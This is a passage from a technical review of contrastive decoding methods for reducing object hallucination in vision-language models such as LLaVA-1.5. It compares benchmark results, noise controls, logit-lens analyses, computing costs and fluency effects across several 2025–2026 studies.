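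Greedy decoding again seems to do at least as well. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) reports a CHAIR score of 7.5% and a Cover of 51.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER with greedy decoding alone. That is less hallucination than SID's 8.0% at nearly the same coverage, even though Lee allowed captions of up to 512 tokens. The two studies may differ in other details, so this comparison is only suggestive.

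*Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) also used AMBER to compare a new decoding method with older ones. Noised-image subtraction and M3ID, which subtracts a prediction made without the image, covered more objects than the new method but hallucinated substantially more.

### Replacing the adjustment with random noise

If the contrastive adjustment contains useful information about the image, replacing it with random numbers should make captions worse. Bendre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B in four steps:

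1. They recorded the adjustments for the ten highest-scoring tokens at every step, which gave about 1.7 million values for the noised image and 1.5 million for SID.
2. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of each set: 0.026 and 0.380 logits for the noised image, 0.088 and 0.851 for SID.
3. They generated captions again, adding random numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation in place of the real adjustments. They limited the draws to the range of the recorded values.
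4. They kept the plausibility cutoff unchanged and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Adjustment | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| Noised image | 57.2% | 17.4% |
| Random, same spread as noised image | 51.4% | 14.1% |
| SID | 51.8% | 15.0% |
| Random, same spread as SID | 51.5% | 15.0% |

The random numbers did as well as SID and better than the noised image, but this doesn't mean that they reduce hallucinations. If each token receives its own draw with a standard deviation of 0.38, the gap between two tokens' logits typically changes by about 0.54, which changes their relative odds by a factor of only 1.7. The control is therefore close to sampling with the cutoff alone, which scored 53.4%.

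Seen this way, the experiment gives little sign that SID's adjustments improve captions beyond what the cutoff does, and it suggests that the noised-image adjustments do some harm. The noised-image adjustments have the same average and spread as the random ones, so their worse score must come from which tokens they favour, unless differences in code contribute. Bendre and colleagues used each method's official code, but the control needed separate code. They also ran the control on only one model, the oldest of the three.

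### Why the same test gives 22% and 50%

For greedy decoding without contrast, Yin and colleagues report a CHAIR-S of 21.6%, while Bendre and colleagues report 50.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A gap this large between baselines would obscure the effect of any method.

Caption length is the most likely reason. Bendre and colleagues asked for a detailed description and allowed up to 1,024 tokens. Yin and colleagues don't specify the prompt or the length limit for their caption scores. They also don't say which of their three models produced those scores, so the model may differ too.

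Lee found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's greedy captions, limited to 512 tokens, averaged 90 words and had a CHAIR-I of 14.4%, close to the 13.9% of Bendre and colleagues. Most captions therefore end long before either study's limit. In the VEGD tests, a limit of 128 tokens still gave a CHAIR-S of 53.0% with sampling, so Yin and colleagues probably needed a much lower limit or a prompt for brief captions to get near 22% with this model. Zhu and colleagues measured a similar greedy score, 20.6%, for LLaVA-1.5.

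Longer captions name more objects and so have more chances for error, but this explains only part of the gap. If the chance of error per object stayed the same, CHAIR-S would rise but CHAIR-I wouldn't. CHAIR-I is also about twice as high in the results of Bendre and colleagues (13.9% against 7.2%), as one would expect if the objects named late in a caption, which a low length limit cuts off, are more often wrong.

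Token limits can vary even within a study. *SAKED* (2026), which proposes another decoding method, normally allows 512 tokens for CHAIR and 64 for AMBER, but it also compares its CHAIR results with greedy decoding at 64, 256 and 512, which shows whether a gain depends on the limit. The limit doesn't seem to explain the poor results of noised-image subtraction, because the method failed to beat greedy decoding in tests by both Yin and colleagues and Bendre and colleagues.

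### How earlier words affect later objects

Even when captions are equally long, a method can change their scores indirectly. A caption that begins with more adjectives may lead the model to name more objects later, whether or not the subtraction helps when the model chooses an object's name.

Chen and colleagues' experiment with neutral and descriptive openings isolates this effect. They selected 120 photographs for which LLaVA-1.5-7B's first sentence contained no hallucinated object, and inserted the neutral or descriptive text after that sentence. The model then continued with ordinary sampling.

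| Opening | Object mentions | Hallucinated mentions | Continuations with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 135 | 32 | 24 of 120 |
| Descriptive | 195 | 47 | 38 of 120 |

After the descriptive opening, the model named 44% more objects and got about the same share of them wrong. CHAIR-S rose because the model mentioned more objects.

The wording of the openings may have exaggerated the difference. The neutral opening contained a remark that it added no specific details or new visual information, which could have discouraged the model from naming objects. The descriptive opening contained a similar but weaker remark.

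This matters for contrastive decoding because all five methods that Chen and colleagues tested made captions more descriptive. The researchers therefore also had the model continue openings written with four of the methods. When they used ordinary decoding for the continuation, the hallucination rate was 21.3% after openings from ordinary decoding, about 22.5% after openings from noised-image subtraction, ICD or SID, and 23.3% after openings from AvisC. These differences are small and have no published error estimates. If they are real, a method could make the right object more likely at a given step but lose part of that benefit because of the text it has already produced.

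### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair test of the subtraction uses the same images, prompt, length limit, decoding rule and cutoff with and without it. Published comparisons often mix decoding rules, so their rankings partly reflect those rules. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) uses the decoding rule from each method's original paper, which means top-p sampling for noised-image subtraction, beam search for two other methods and greedy decoding for two more.

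Comparing captions of equal length isn't enough either, because a caption can stay long while naming fewer objects. Lee studied this in versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that had been fine-tuned to prefer answers with less hallucination. One of them, RLAIF-V, wrote slightly longer captions than the original model (93 words against 90) but named only 2.2 kinds of object per caption, down from 3.2. Its CHAIR-I fell from 14.4% to 3.4%, but the share of annotated objects it mentioned also fell, from 80.5% to 68.4%.

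To measure how much of such a gain comes from naming fewer objects, Lee made the original model stop earlier by adding a constant to the logit of the end marker. With greedy decoding, this produces the same caption, cut off earlier. Lee chose the constant so that the shortened captions mentioned the same share of annotated objects as the fine-tuned model's. On two sets of 500 COCO photographs, stopping early reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement in CHAIR-I for three of the four fine-tuned models. When Lee matched the captions by number of words instead, it reproduced at most 22%, so a comparison at equal length would have hidden most of the effect.

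Some contrastive methods mention fewer of the objects present, as M3ID did in its detailed captions from the smaller LLaVA model. Without a comparison at equal coverage, it's hard to tell how much of a drop in hallucination comes from better recognition and how much from leaving out uncertain objects. The same problem affects the most favourable recent result. *Instruction-Evidence Contrastive Dual-Stream Decoding for Grounded Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) reports that its method reduced CHAIR scores by over 85% on LLaVA-1.5 and by up to 98% on InstructBLIP, but on AMBER the method covered fewer objects than decoding with the instruction alone, and the loss was larger for InstructBLIP.

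Repetition can distort CHAIR-I as well. A method that leads a model to mention a real dog three times instead of once would lower CHAIR-I without removing any invented objects. In Lee's tests, 57% to 65% of object mentions repeated something the same caption had already named. For the original model, 14.4% of all object mentions were hallucinated, but the figure rises to 26.4% if each kind of object counts only once per caption.

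## Does the subtraction itself favour objects that are really there?

When the reference is a noised image, the subtraction does almost nothing to favour objects that are in the picture. Two studies from 2026 independently found this by examining the contrastive adjustments themselves instead of benchmark scores. Their results differ for SID, which keeps only the least attended image tokens, and for instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), mostly because they used different types of questions.

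### Where in the network the answer forms

LLaVA-1.5-7B passes each token through 32 layers before it produces logits. Bendre and colleagues examined those layers with the logit lens, a technique that sends a layer's intermediate result straight to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. For each of 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs, they recorded the margin (the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No") at every layer in both the original and reference branches. The original margin minus the reference margin is the shift that the subtraction adds at α = 1. A positive shift pushes the answer towards "Yes".

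They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's internal state to detect whether the object in the question was present, and another to detect whether the model would wrongly answer "Yes". The score for both is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Layer | Finding with a noised-image reference |
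|---|---|
| 8 | The classifier detects object presence (AUC 0.958) |
| 12 | The classifier detects a wrong "Yes" (AUC 0.970) |
| 0–12 | The shift on wrong "Yes" answers averages only 0.19 logits |
| 19 | The shift peaks at +17.88 |
| 32 (output) | +3.32 remains |

The model therefore has enough information to reject an absent object well before the two branches differ much. Layers 20 to 32 then cancel about four fifths of the peak shift, and the remainder pushes hallucinated answers further towards "Yes".

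The gap in depth doesn't prove that the shift is uninformed. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so a difference that arises at layer 19 can use information from layer 8, as Bendre and colleagues acknowledge. The output step is designed to read the last layer and may exaggerate differences in earlier ones, so the size of the peak is also uncertain, and the final layer gives a more direct test.

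### Can the shift tell a wrong "Yes" from a right one?

The model answered "Yes" correctly to 3,453 questions and wrongly to about 260. A useful shift would push the wrong answers towards "No" and leave the right ones unchanged. Bendre and colleagues ranked all the "Yes" answers by how strongly the shift pushed them towards "No", and calculated how well this ranking separated the wrong answers from the right ones.

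| Reference | AUC | Mean shift, wrong "Yes" | Mean shift, right "Yes" | Wrong "Yes" pushed further towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noised image | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

The shift from the noised image separates the two groups no better than chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.49 to 0.55. ICD and SID do better than chance, but neither corrects many answers. ICD pushes in the right direction, but only by 0.17 logits, which rarely changes an answer because the median margin on these questions is 3.16 logits. SID's ranking is better because it pushes wrong answers towards "Yes" less strongly than right ones, but it still pushes most wrong answers in the wrong direction.

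A score near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too crude to find a real effect. To check, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift that used the presence classifier to push towards "No" whenever the object was probably absent, and this shift reached an AUC of 0.89. They then added a small selective push to each method's real shift and increased it until the test detected it. For the noised image, a push of 0.15 logits was enough, while the actual shift averages 3.64 logits in size. The test would therefore have detected even a slight preference for objects that are present.

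Their explanation is that the reference branch still contains most of the information about which objects are present. If seeing the object adds four logits to the margin in both branches, the subtraction removes all four, and the shift contains no information about whether the object is there. This explanation fits ICD well, because its reference branch receives the intact image and a classifier trained on that branch still detects presence with an AUC of 0.94.

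Cancellation explains the other two methods less well. The same classifier scores 0.78 on the noised-image branch and 0.80 on SID's, so both references lose a similar amount of information about presence, but SID's shift is somewhat selective and the noised image's isn't. A classifier can also detect information in a branch that has little effect on the branch's answers.

Even SID's AUC may overstate what its reference adds. A model is often less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so if SID's shift simply grows with the model's original confidence, it will separate the groups without adding any new information. The published averages suggest something like this. SID's mean shift is +0.63 over all 9,000 questions, which implies a mean of about −1.0 on the questions the model answered "No". On average, SID therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already preferred,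 which makes sampled answers less random but changes few greedy ones. This strengthening also fits the finding that replacing SID's shifts with their average slightly improved its accuracy.

### Attention to the image

If the noise hides something in the picture that prompted a wrong answer, we should expect a shift towards "Yes". In Li and colleagues' masking experiment, hiding the misleading object lowered the margin by 0.75 logits more than masking an equal area elsewhere. For similar questions that the model correctly answered "No", the difference was only 0.02.

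The same work also supports the view that the middle layers matter most. Li and colleagues compared questions about present objects that the model answered correctly with similar questions that it answered incorrectly. In layers 10 to 20, attention on the object, relative to its size, was about 1.7 times as high for the correct answers. In layers 21 to 31, the ratio was only about 1.25.

In *ASCD*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) measured how distorted inputs change attention. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on 500 COCO photographs with increasing amounts of noise, and with increasingly firm prefixes telling the model to be confused. Both changes shifted attention from image tokens to text tokens, and stronger versions shifted more. The largest changes marked on their chart are a fall of 0.0121 and a rise of 0.0137, each roughly one percentage point if these are shares of total attention.

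This supports part of the reasoning behind contrastive decoding, because the reference branch does rely less on the image, but it doesn't show that the difference between the branches favours real objects. In the same study, subtracting the noised-image prediction raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 53.2% to 56.8% with greedy decoding. Across three models and three decoding rules, it raised CHAIR-S in eight of nine cases and left it unchanged in the ninth. *Same Attention, Different Truths* links hallucination to what the model attends to rather than how much it attends, which would explain why a general loss of attention is a poor guide to which objects are really there.

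ASCD changes attention directly. In the reference branch, it weakens attention to the few image tokens that receive the most, and in the original branch, it strengthens attention heads that normally concentrate on text. CHAIR-S fell to 35.6% with greedy decoding. Weakening the most attended tokens worked better than weaking the same number of random ones, so it seems to matter which visual information the reference loses. But ASCD also alters the original branch, so the improvement can't be attributed to the subtraction alone.

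### Which words in a caption gain?

Bendre and colleagues extended their test to captions from three models. Whenever a caption named an object, they checked whether the adjustment had raised or lowered that word's logit. They did the same for every object name among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, whether or not the model chose it. The table shows the share of words whose logits each method raised, with the remainder being those it lowered.

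| Model and reference | Real, written | Hallucinated, written | Real, top ten | Hallucinated, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, noised image | 61.1% | 66.5% | 53.3% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ICD | 59.9% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 63.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SID | 60.8% | 51.1% | 58.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, noised image | 37.5% | 51.1% | 37.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ICD | 55.1% | 53.9% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
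| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SID | 70.5% | 61.3% | 58.2% | 51.9% |
| InternVL3-8B, noised image | 54.7% | 68.3% | 45.0% | 45.9% |
| InternVL3-8B, ICD | 51.8% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| InternVL3-8B, SID | 90.6% | 87.6% | 66.0% | 56.2% |

Every method raised the scores of more than half of the hallucinated words that the models wrote. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the adjustments contain no signal about hallucination. But the written words are a biased sample, which weakens that conclusion. A word is more likely to appear in the caption if the adjustment raised its score, and the count leaves out hallucinations that the subtraction prevented.

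The other problem is that the sign of an adjustment doesn't by itself show whether a word became more or less likely. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a method can raise a hallucinated word's logit and still make the word less likely if it raises the competing words' logits more. Comparing the adjustments for real and hallucinated objects is more informative. SID raised real objects more often than hallucinated ones in all six comparisons, and its average adjustment was 0.34 to 0.70 logits higher for real objects. The noised image and ICD showed no such advantage among the top ten candidates.

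A higher average adjustment for real objects doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations, because the real and hallucinated words may be candidates at different steps. This may be why SID's captions scored no better than captions generated with random numbers in place of its adjustments.

Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, looked at the steps where hallucinations occur. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption 500 COCO photographs with greedy decoding, then ran the same captions through the model without the image. At each step they recorded the highest score for any object in the photograph and for any object absent from it. They call the scores probabilities, but the values are far above 1 and must be logits.

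| Steps | Object | With image | Without image | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 88,706 | Real | 24.49 | 21.83 | +2.66 |
| All 88,706 | Absent | 20.24 | 22.66 | −2.42 |
| 190 with a hallucination | Real | 32.00 | 30.26 | +1.74 |
| 190 with a hallucination | Absent | 36.44 | 35.23 | +1.21 |

Over whole captions, subtracting predictions made without the image favours real objects by about five logits. But most of those steps don't involve a choice between objects, and at the 190 steps where the model named an absent object, the advantage shrinks to about half a logit. The highest-scoring real object trails the absent one by 4.44 logits at these steps, so the subtraction at α = 1 would reduce the gap only to 3.91. The default plausibility cutoff of 2.30 logits would typically have excluded the real object already.

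These are averages, and individual steps will differ. There are also many more absent objects than real ones, so the absent group has more chances of a high score. Still, the averages suggest that the contrast is weakest at the points in a caption where it is most needed.

A third study, *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the adjustment can identify hallucinated words after they are generated. It set the image features to zero in the reference and compared each word's log-probability with and without them. In 100 captions, the image raised the log-probability of hallucinated words by 0.185 on average and that of all other words by 0.211. This change identified hallucinated words only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.574). However, the other words seem to include ones like "the" and "and", which hardly depend on the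 image, so a comparison with real objects alone might show a clearer difference.

Zhao and colleagues argue that their measure is better than the model's own uncertainty. On 50 photographs, it scored 0.588, against 0.380 for entropy and 0.401 for confidence. But reversing the entropy ranking raises its score to 0.620, so at least on this small sample, a single run of the model gave about as much information as the contrast between two runs.

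Zhao and colleagues also found the decline that Favero and colleagues had measured over the length of a caption. On LLaVA-1.5, the average gap fell from 0.39 in the first half of a caption to 0.07 in the second. In *First Logit Boosting*, Ha, Baek and So (2026) tracked the scores of real and hallucinated objects under noised-image subtraction, ICD and the image-free method M3ID. With all three, the scores of real objects still fell and those of hallucinated objects rose as the text got longer.

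### CONCOR: making objects compete

In CONCOR, Chen and colleagues avoided the problems of captions by asking multiple-choice questions. Each of 2,000 COCO photographs has five candidate objects, one present and four absent, and the model must answer with a letter from A to E. Chen and colleagues chose the absent objects using COCO's statistics on which objects appear together. In one photograph, the annotated objects are a backpack, a book, a mobile phone and a knife. The correct answer is the backpack, and the four wrong candidates are:

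- a person, because people appear in 90% of the photographs that contain a backpack;
- a dining table, which has the highest average association with all four annotated objects among the remaining candidates;
- a zebra, which almost never appears with any of them;
- a sink, chosen at random.

The model answers each question five times, with the candidates rotated so that each appears once under every letter. This prevents a preference for a particular letter from affecting the result. A question counts as correct if at least three of the five answers are right.

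For each candidate, Chen and colleagues calculate the contrastive adjustment before applying any cutoff. They then take

margin = adjustment of the present object − average adjustment of the absent objects.

A positive margin means that the subtraction helps the present object relative to the average absent one. This applies the condition for a helpful contrast directly, without the effects of a cutoff or of earlier words in a caption. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are:

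| Reference | Mean margin | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Noised image | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Noise again showed no useful preference, correcting 62 answers and spoiling 100. ICD made small adjustments that were nearly always in the right direction, correcting 135 answers and spoiling 8. AvisC, whose reference keeps only the image tokens that receive the most attention, corrected 255 and spoiled 15. SID corrected the most, 288, but also spoiled 81.

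The size of the wrong adjustments explains why a higher α helped ICD and AvisC but hurt SID. On the answers that SID changed from correct to wrong, it reduced the present object's lead over the absent object that replaced it by an average of 2.28 logits, compared with 0.35 for ICD and 0.81 for AvisC. A correct answer with a lead of 3 logits would stay correct after a loss of 2.28, but at α = 3 the loss would be 6.84 and the absent object would win. Chen and colleagues don't report separate counts of corrected and spoiled answers at α = 3, but SID's lower accuracy means that the extra errors outnumbered the extra corrections.

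The results also depend on the model. This table gives accuracy at α = 1, with the share of positive margins in brackets.

| Model | None | Noised image | ICD | SID | AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.2% | 85.1% (60.8%) | 87.7% (83.3%) | 93.0% (97.0%) | 91.0% (98.5%) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 47.2% | 41.2% (33.9%) | 41.7% (42.4%) | 50.1% (75.1%) | 71.3% (97.2%) |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 21.8% | 20.6% (40.9%) | 12.8% (5.6%) | 31.6% (88.3%) | 39.8% (92.0%) |

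Subtracting predictions made from a noisy image lowered accuracy on all four models, including LLaVA-1.5-13B, where most margins were positive. The margin compares the present object with the average absent one, so even when it is positive, the strongest absent object can still gain on the present one. ICD's behaviour reversed on the larger InstructBLIP. On 94% of questions, the branch with the "confused" prefix gave the present object at least as large an advantage as the original branch did, so subtracting it did harm.

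The InstructBLIP results are surprising because noise had reduced that model's false "Yes" answers and hallucinated captions in earlier tests. InstructBLIP's low baseline accuracy suggests that it struggles with the multiple-choice format, so CONCOR may be a poor measure of how the subtraction affects its captions.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5-7B with smaller sets of 200 images. They changed how they chose the absent objects, removed 10% or 20% of the object annotations, and used photographs from two other datasets, Open Images and Objects365. The order of the mean margins stayed the same throughout, with AvisC first, then SID, ICD and noise.

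### What a positive margin can hide

A reference that contains no information can still produce a positive margin. Suppose the original logits for the photograph with the backpack are 6.5 for "person", 6.0 for "backpack", 3 for "dining table", 2 for "sink" and 1 for "zebra", and the reference gives all five a logit of zero. Each adjustment equals the original logit. The average for the four absent objects is 3.1, so the margin is 6.0 − 3.1 = +2.9, and the question counts as moved in the right direction.

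But the subtraction only doubles the original logits. "Person" is now ahead by 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the probability of sampling "backpack" falls from 37% to 27%. The margin is positive because the model already scored the backpack above the average absent object, not because the contrast corrected the mistake.

This matters most for AvisC. The image tokens that its reference keeps seem to contain little useful detail, so its margins could largely repeat the model's original preferences. CONCOR's accuracy figures don't rule this out, because the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, where a sharper distribution alone could raise accuracy. Sharpening would also explain why AvisC improved further at α = 3.

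Sharpening can't explain the falls in accuracy for noise and SID at α = 3, because it rarely harms a model that is usually right. The falls must come from adjustments that favoured particular absent objects. The noise and SID references do contain information about individual objects, but that information is sometimes misleading.

### Why the studies disagree about SID and ICD

The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies obtained their main results on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their code differs somewhat. For example, Chen and colleagues replaced LLaVA's system prompt with the disturbed instruction, and kept 100 of the 576 image tokens for SID. But on POPE, both they and Bendre and colleagues found that SID pushed answers towards "Yes" and ICD towards "No", and the two studies disagree only on other tasks.

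In a yes-or-no question, a general shift towards "Yes" affects the answer whatever the object is. SID's mean shifts of +1.61 on wrong answers and +3.11 on right ones amount to a common shift of 1.61 plus an extra 1.5 for objects that are present. POPE accuracy reflects both parts. In a multiple-choice question, the common shift applies to all five candidates and largely cancels out, leaving the part that differs between them. SID can therefore look biased on POPE and selective on CONCOR. Its higher average adjustments for real objects in captions also suggest that it is selective.

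For ICD, the studies differ mainly in how much the effect mattered. The adjustment favoured present objects by 0.11 logits on POPE and 0.39 on CONCOR. Bendre and colleagues used greedy decoding, where a change that small almost never alters an answer because the typical lead is about three logits. Chen and colleagues used sampling, where any increase in the right answer's probability produces some extra correct answers.

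Two simple additions to CONCOR, greedy decoding and ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.5, would help to settle the remaining question. If SID and AvisC still corrected more answers than they spoiled under greedy decoding, their references would have to be adding something the original prediction lacks.

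## What do these methods cost in fluency, detail and computing time?

Visual contrastive decoding roughly doubles the time a model takes to answer. Most comparisons with greedy decoding find that it also lowers the quality of the text, but estimates of the loss range from a few percent to three quarters of a model's score.

### Why the second branch is expensive

Every layer of a language model stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, so that attention can use them without reprocessing the whole text at each step. The reference branch can't reuse the original branch's vectors because its image tokens are different, which changes the keys and values for those tokens and all the text that follows. Each new token therefore needs a second pass through the model and a second set of stored vectors.

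In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each key and each value contains 4,096 numbers in each of the 32 layers. At two bytes per number, the keys and values take up about half a megabyte per token, or 0.3 GB for the 576 image tokens. The model's weights take up about 14 GB, so the extra memory matters less than the extra time.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) measured both effects in *ClearSight*, using greedy decoding on a single A800 graphics card with 80 GB of memory. The same three researchers wrote *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. The times below are averages per example. NoCaps is a captioning test built around objects that COCO's captions don't cover. The prompt asked for one sentence.

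| Test and output | Model | Ordinary | Noised image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, one word | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.111 s | 0.210 s | 1.9 |
| POPE, one word | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.173 s | 0.392 s | 2.3 |
| NoCaps, one sentence | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.488 s | 1.058 s | 2.2 |
| NoCaps, one sentence | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.604 s | 1.426 s | 2.4 |

Memory use rose from 14.5 to 15.7 GB for the smaller model and from 26.7 to 27.8 GB for the larger one. The stored vectors take up only part of this increase, so temporary working memory probably accounts for the rest.

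Later papers report similar or larger slowdowns. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026) found that subtracting predictions made from a noised image raised LLaVA-1.5's average time from 2.81 to 5.54 seconds for captions of up to 128 tokens. *HTDC* (Liu, 2026) reports a rise from 61 to 169 milliseconds per token on MME, or 178%. Neither paper names the graphics card used.

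All three papers describe two separate passes. Running the branches as a batch of two could be much faster for a single user, because most of the time per token is spent reading the model's weights from memory, and a batch reads them once for both branches. At 2 TB per second, reading 14 GB of weights takes about 7 milliseconds. Batching saves less time on the first pass, when the hundreds of image tokens already keep the processor busy, and it doesn't reduce the number of stored vectors. Batching the branches also helps little on a busy server, which already batches requests from many users, and every reference branch takes a place that another request could have used.

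A reference prediction made without an image takes less computation in principle. If the prompt has 60 text tokens, the reference's first pass covers 60 tokens instead of 636 and stores proportionally fewer vectors. But each new token still has to pass through every layer, so the saving matters less as the answer gets longer. Jo and colleagues also timed PAI, a method that subtracts an image-free prediction and strengthens attention to the image. PAI took 6.42 seconds per caption, longer than the noised-image method, though the changes to attention may explain the difference.

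SID drops most image tokens after the first few layers, which can save a little more computation. Bendre and colleagues point out that its reference pass repeats only the remaining layers, on a much shorter sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, that is about 58 image tokens in 29 of the 32 layers. The hardware still has to read most of the model's weights twice unless the two branches run as a batch.

### Contrasting inside the attention layers

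Jo and colleagues avoid the second pass by making the contrast inside each attention layer. Their method, Attention-space Contrastive Guidance (ACG), calculates the attention output for the current token twice. The first calculation uses all earlier tokens and the second leaves out the image tokens. Both use the same keys and values, and the rest of the layer runs only once. With O as the ordinary output and T as the text-only output, the basic formula is

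O + γ · (O − T),

where γ is the contrast strength.

The text-only output only approximates what the model would compute without an image, because earlier layers have already mixed visual information into the text tokens and hiding the image tokens shifts their share of attention onto the text. To limit the resulting distortion, ACG removes the part of O − T that points in the same direction as T. For example, if O is (3, 2) and T is (2, 0), the difference is (1, 2). ACG keeps only (0, 2), and at γ = 1 the result is (3, 4).

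Jo and colleagues compared the approximation with a real image-free pass on 500 POPE questions and found that the two shared 70.5% of their ten most likely tokens. The correction for distortion also seems to reduce hallucination. At a similar balance between correct and missing objects, CHAIR-I was 4.8% with the correction and 8.8% without it.

ACG took 3.34 seconds per caption, 19% longer than ordinary decoding. A version that changes only the first eight layers took 2.96 seconds, 5% longer than ordinary decoding, and had a CHAIR-I of 7.3%. Jo and colleagues report a CHAIR-I of 18.3% for ordinary decoding, but this looks too high. In their separate experiment with increasing noise, the unmodified model had a CHAIR-I of 12.1% on clear images, close to what other groups measured with greedy decoding, so the real improvement is probably smaller than it appears.

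Moving the contrast into the attention layers doesn't always save a forward pass. *Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which aims for more coherent text, subtracts the attention weights of a noised-image branch from those of the original-image branch, so it still needs both. This amplifies the original attention to positions where noise reduces attention, and lowers it where noise increases attention.

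### Contrasting only when the model hesitates

Liu's method, HTDC, runs extra passes only at steps where the model seems undecided. It reads a provisional prediction from several of the later layers and checks whether each layer continues the trend of the previous ones. If the predictions keep moving in the same direction, HTDC leaves the result alone. If they waver, it runs two more passes, one with a weakened image and one with the real image but without the content of the question. The new score for each candidate answer is

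s = sₒ + w · [λ₁ · (sₒ − s₁) + λ₂ · (sₒ − s₂)],

where sₒ is the original score, s₁ and s₂ are the scores from the two extra passes, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strength. The weight w increases with hesitation, from 0 to 1.

On MME, HTDC intervened at 5.3% of steps. It runs two extra passes at each of those steps, so the average is about 1.11 passes per token, and the measured time rose by 17%. The saving may be smaller for captions, because MME answers are very short. An extra branch has to process all the text written since its last use before it can make a prediction. M3ID's confidence threshold could save passes in a similar way, because it depends only on the original prediction.

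The weakened image contributed little to HTDC's results. Removing the pass that uses it left CHAIR-S at 11.6% and raised accuracy on POPE from 86.9% to 87.3%. CHAIR-S returned to the baseline of 18.2% without the pass that removes the question's content. These results are therefore weak evidence that occasional visual contrast is enough.

In *ClearSight*, Yin and colleagues propose replacing the contrast with stronger attention to the image, applied in a few middle layers and only to the half of the attention heads that already attend to it most. Their method took 0.489 seconds per NoCaps caption, compared with 0.488 for ordinary decoding, and raised accuracy on random COCO questions from 88.2% to 89.8%. Like the image-biased branch described earlier, it could also strengthen a misreading of the image.

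### Models behind an interface

Contrastive decoding needs the scores of all plausible tokens in both branches, and it must add the chosen token to both texts before the next step. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but companies that offer a model through an online interface often return only the text, or log-probabilities for a short list of likely tokens.

Log-probabilities would work as well as logits, but a short list of them may omit the most important values. The plausibility cutoff keeps only a few candidate words, and the original branch's list would usually include them. The reference's list may omit some of them, especially if noise made them very unlikely, and those words should gain most from the subtraction. For a yes-or-no question, a list that includes both answers is enough. A 100-token caption would need about 200 requests, each continuing a partly written answer,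 which many interfaces don't allow.

Customers of a closed model usually can't use contrastive decoding, though the company that runs the model can. The designs that need less computing are even harder for customers to use. ACG changes the attention calculation, and HTDC reads the intermediate layers, which, as Liu acknowledges, rules out models available only through an interface.

### Fluency

A model given a noised image still predicts grammatical text, so the subtraction can penalise words that grammar requires. The cutoff can block an ungrammatical replacement, as it blocked "kite" in the beach example, but it doesn't prevent milder effects. After "A dog is lying on", suppose "the" has a probability of 60% with the real image and 80% with the noised one, while "sand" has 8% and 0.4%. Both words pass the cutoff. At α = 1, each word's score is its real-image probability multiplied by the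 ratio of that probability to the noised-image one. "Sand" scores 1.6 and "the" scores 0.45, so "sand" becomes the more likely choice. "A dog is lying on sand" is still grammatical, but text can become abrupt if the model repeatedly chooses the most specific word. Zhu and colleagues found a related problem in image-biased decoding, where extra attention to the image rarely favoured the right function word.

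Chen and colleagues describe invalid tokens, sudden changes of topic and broken structure in text from contrastive decoding. They attribute these problems to the penalty on common words such as "the" and "of". In their explanation, they simplify the formula to the original probability divided by a power of the reference probability. The actual formula also raises the original probability to the power 1 + α, which protects likely words more than their explanation implies.

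They also found that noised-image subtraction did worse than ordinary decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B, both on four standard measures of caption quality (CIDEr, METEOR, ROUGE-L and BLEU) and in ratings by GPT-5. The four measures compare a caption's wording with that of captions written by people. A fluent caption can score badly because it names the wrong objects, includes more detail or uses different words, so these results don't isolate grammar or coherence.

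NoCaps has the same limitation, since it uses CIDEr, which gives more weight to matching phrases that are rare in other captions. The size of the loss also varies greatly between two studies by the same researchers, both using greedy decoding:

| Study and model | Ordinary | Noised image | Disturbed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClearSight*, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.7 | 65.7 | 62.3 |
| *ClearSight*, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82.6 | 68.9 | 60.3 |
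| *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, model not named | 83.8 | 81.2 | not reported |

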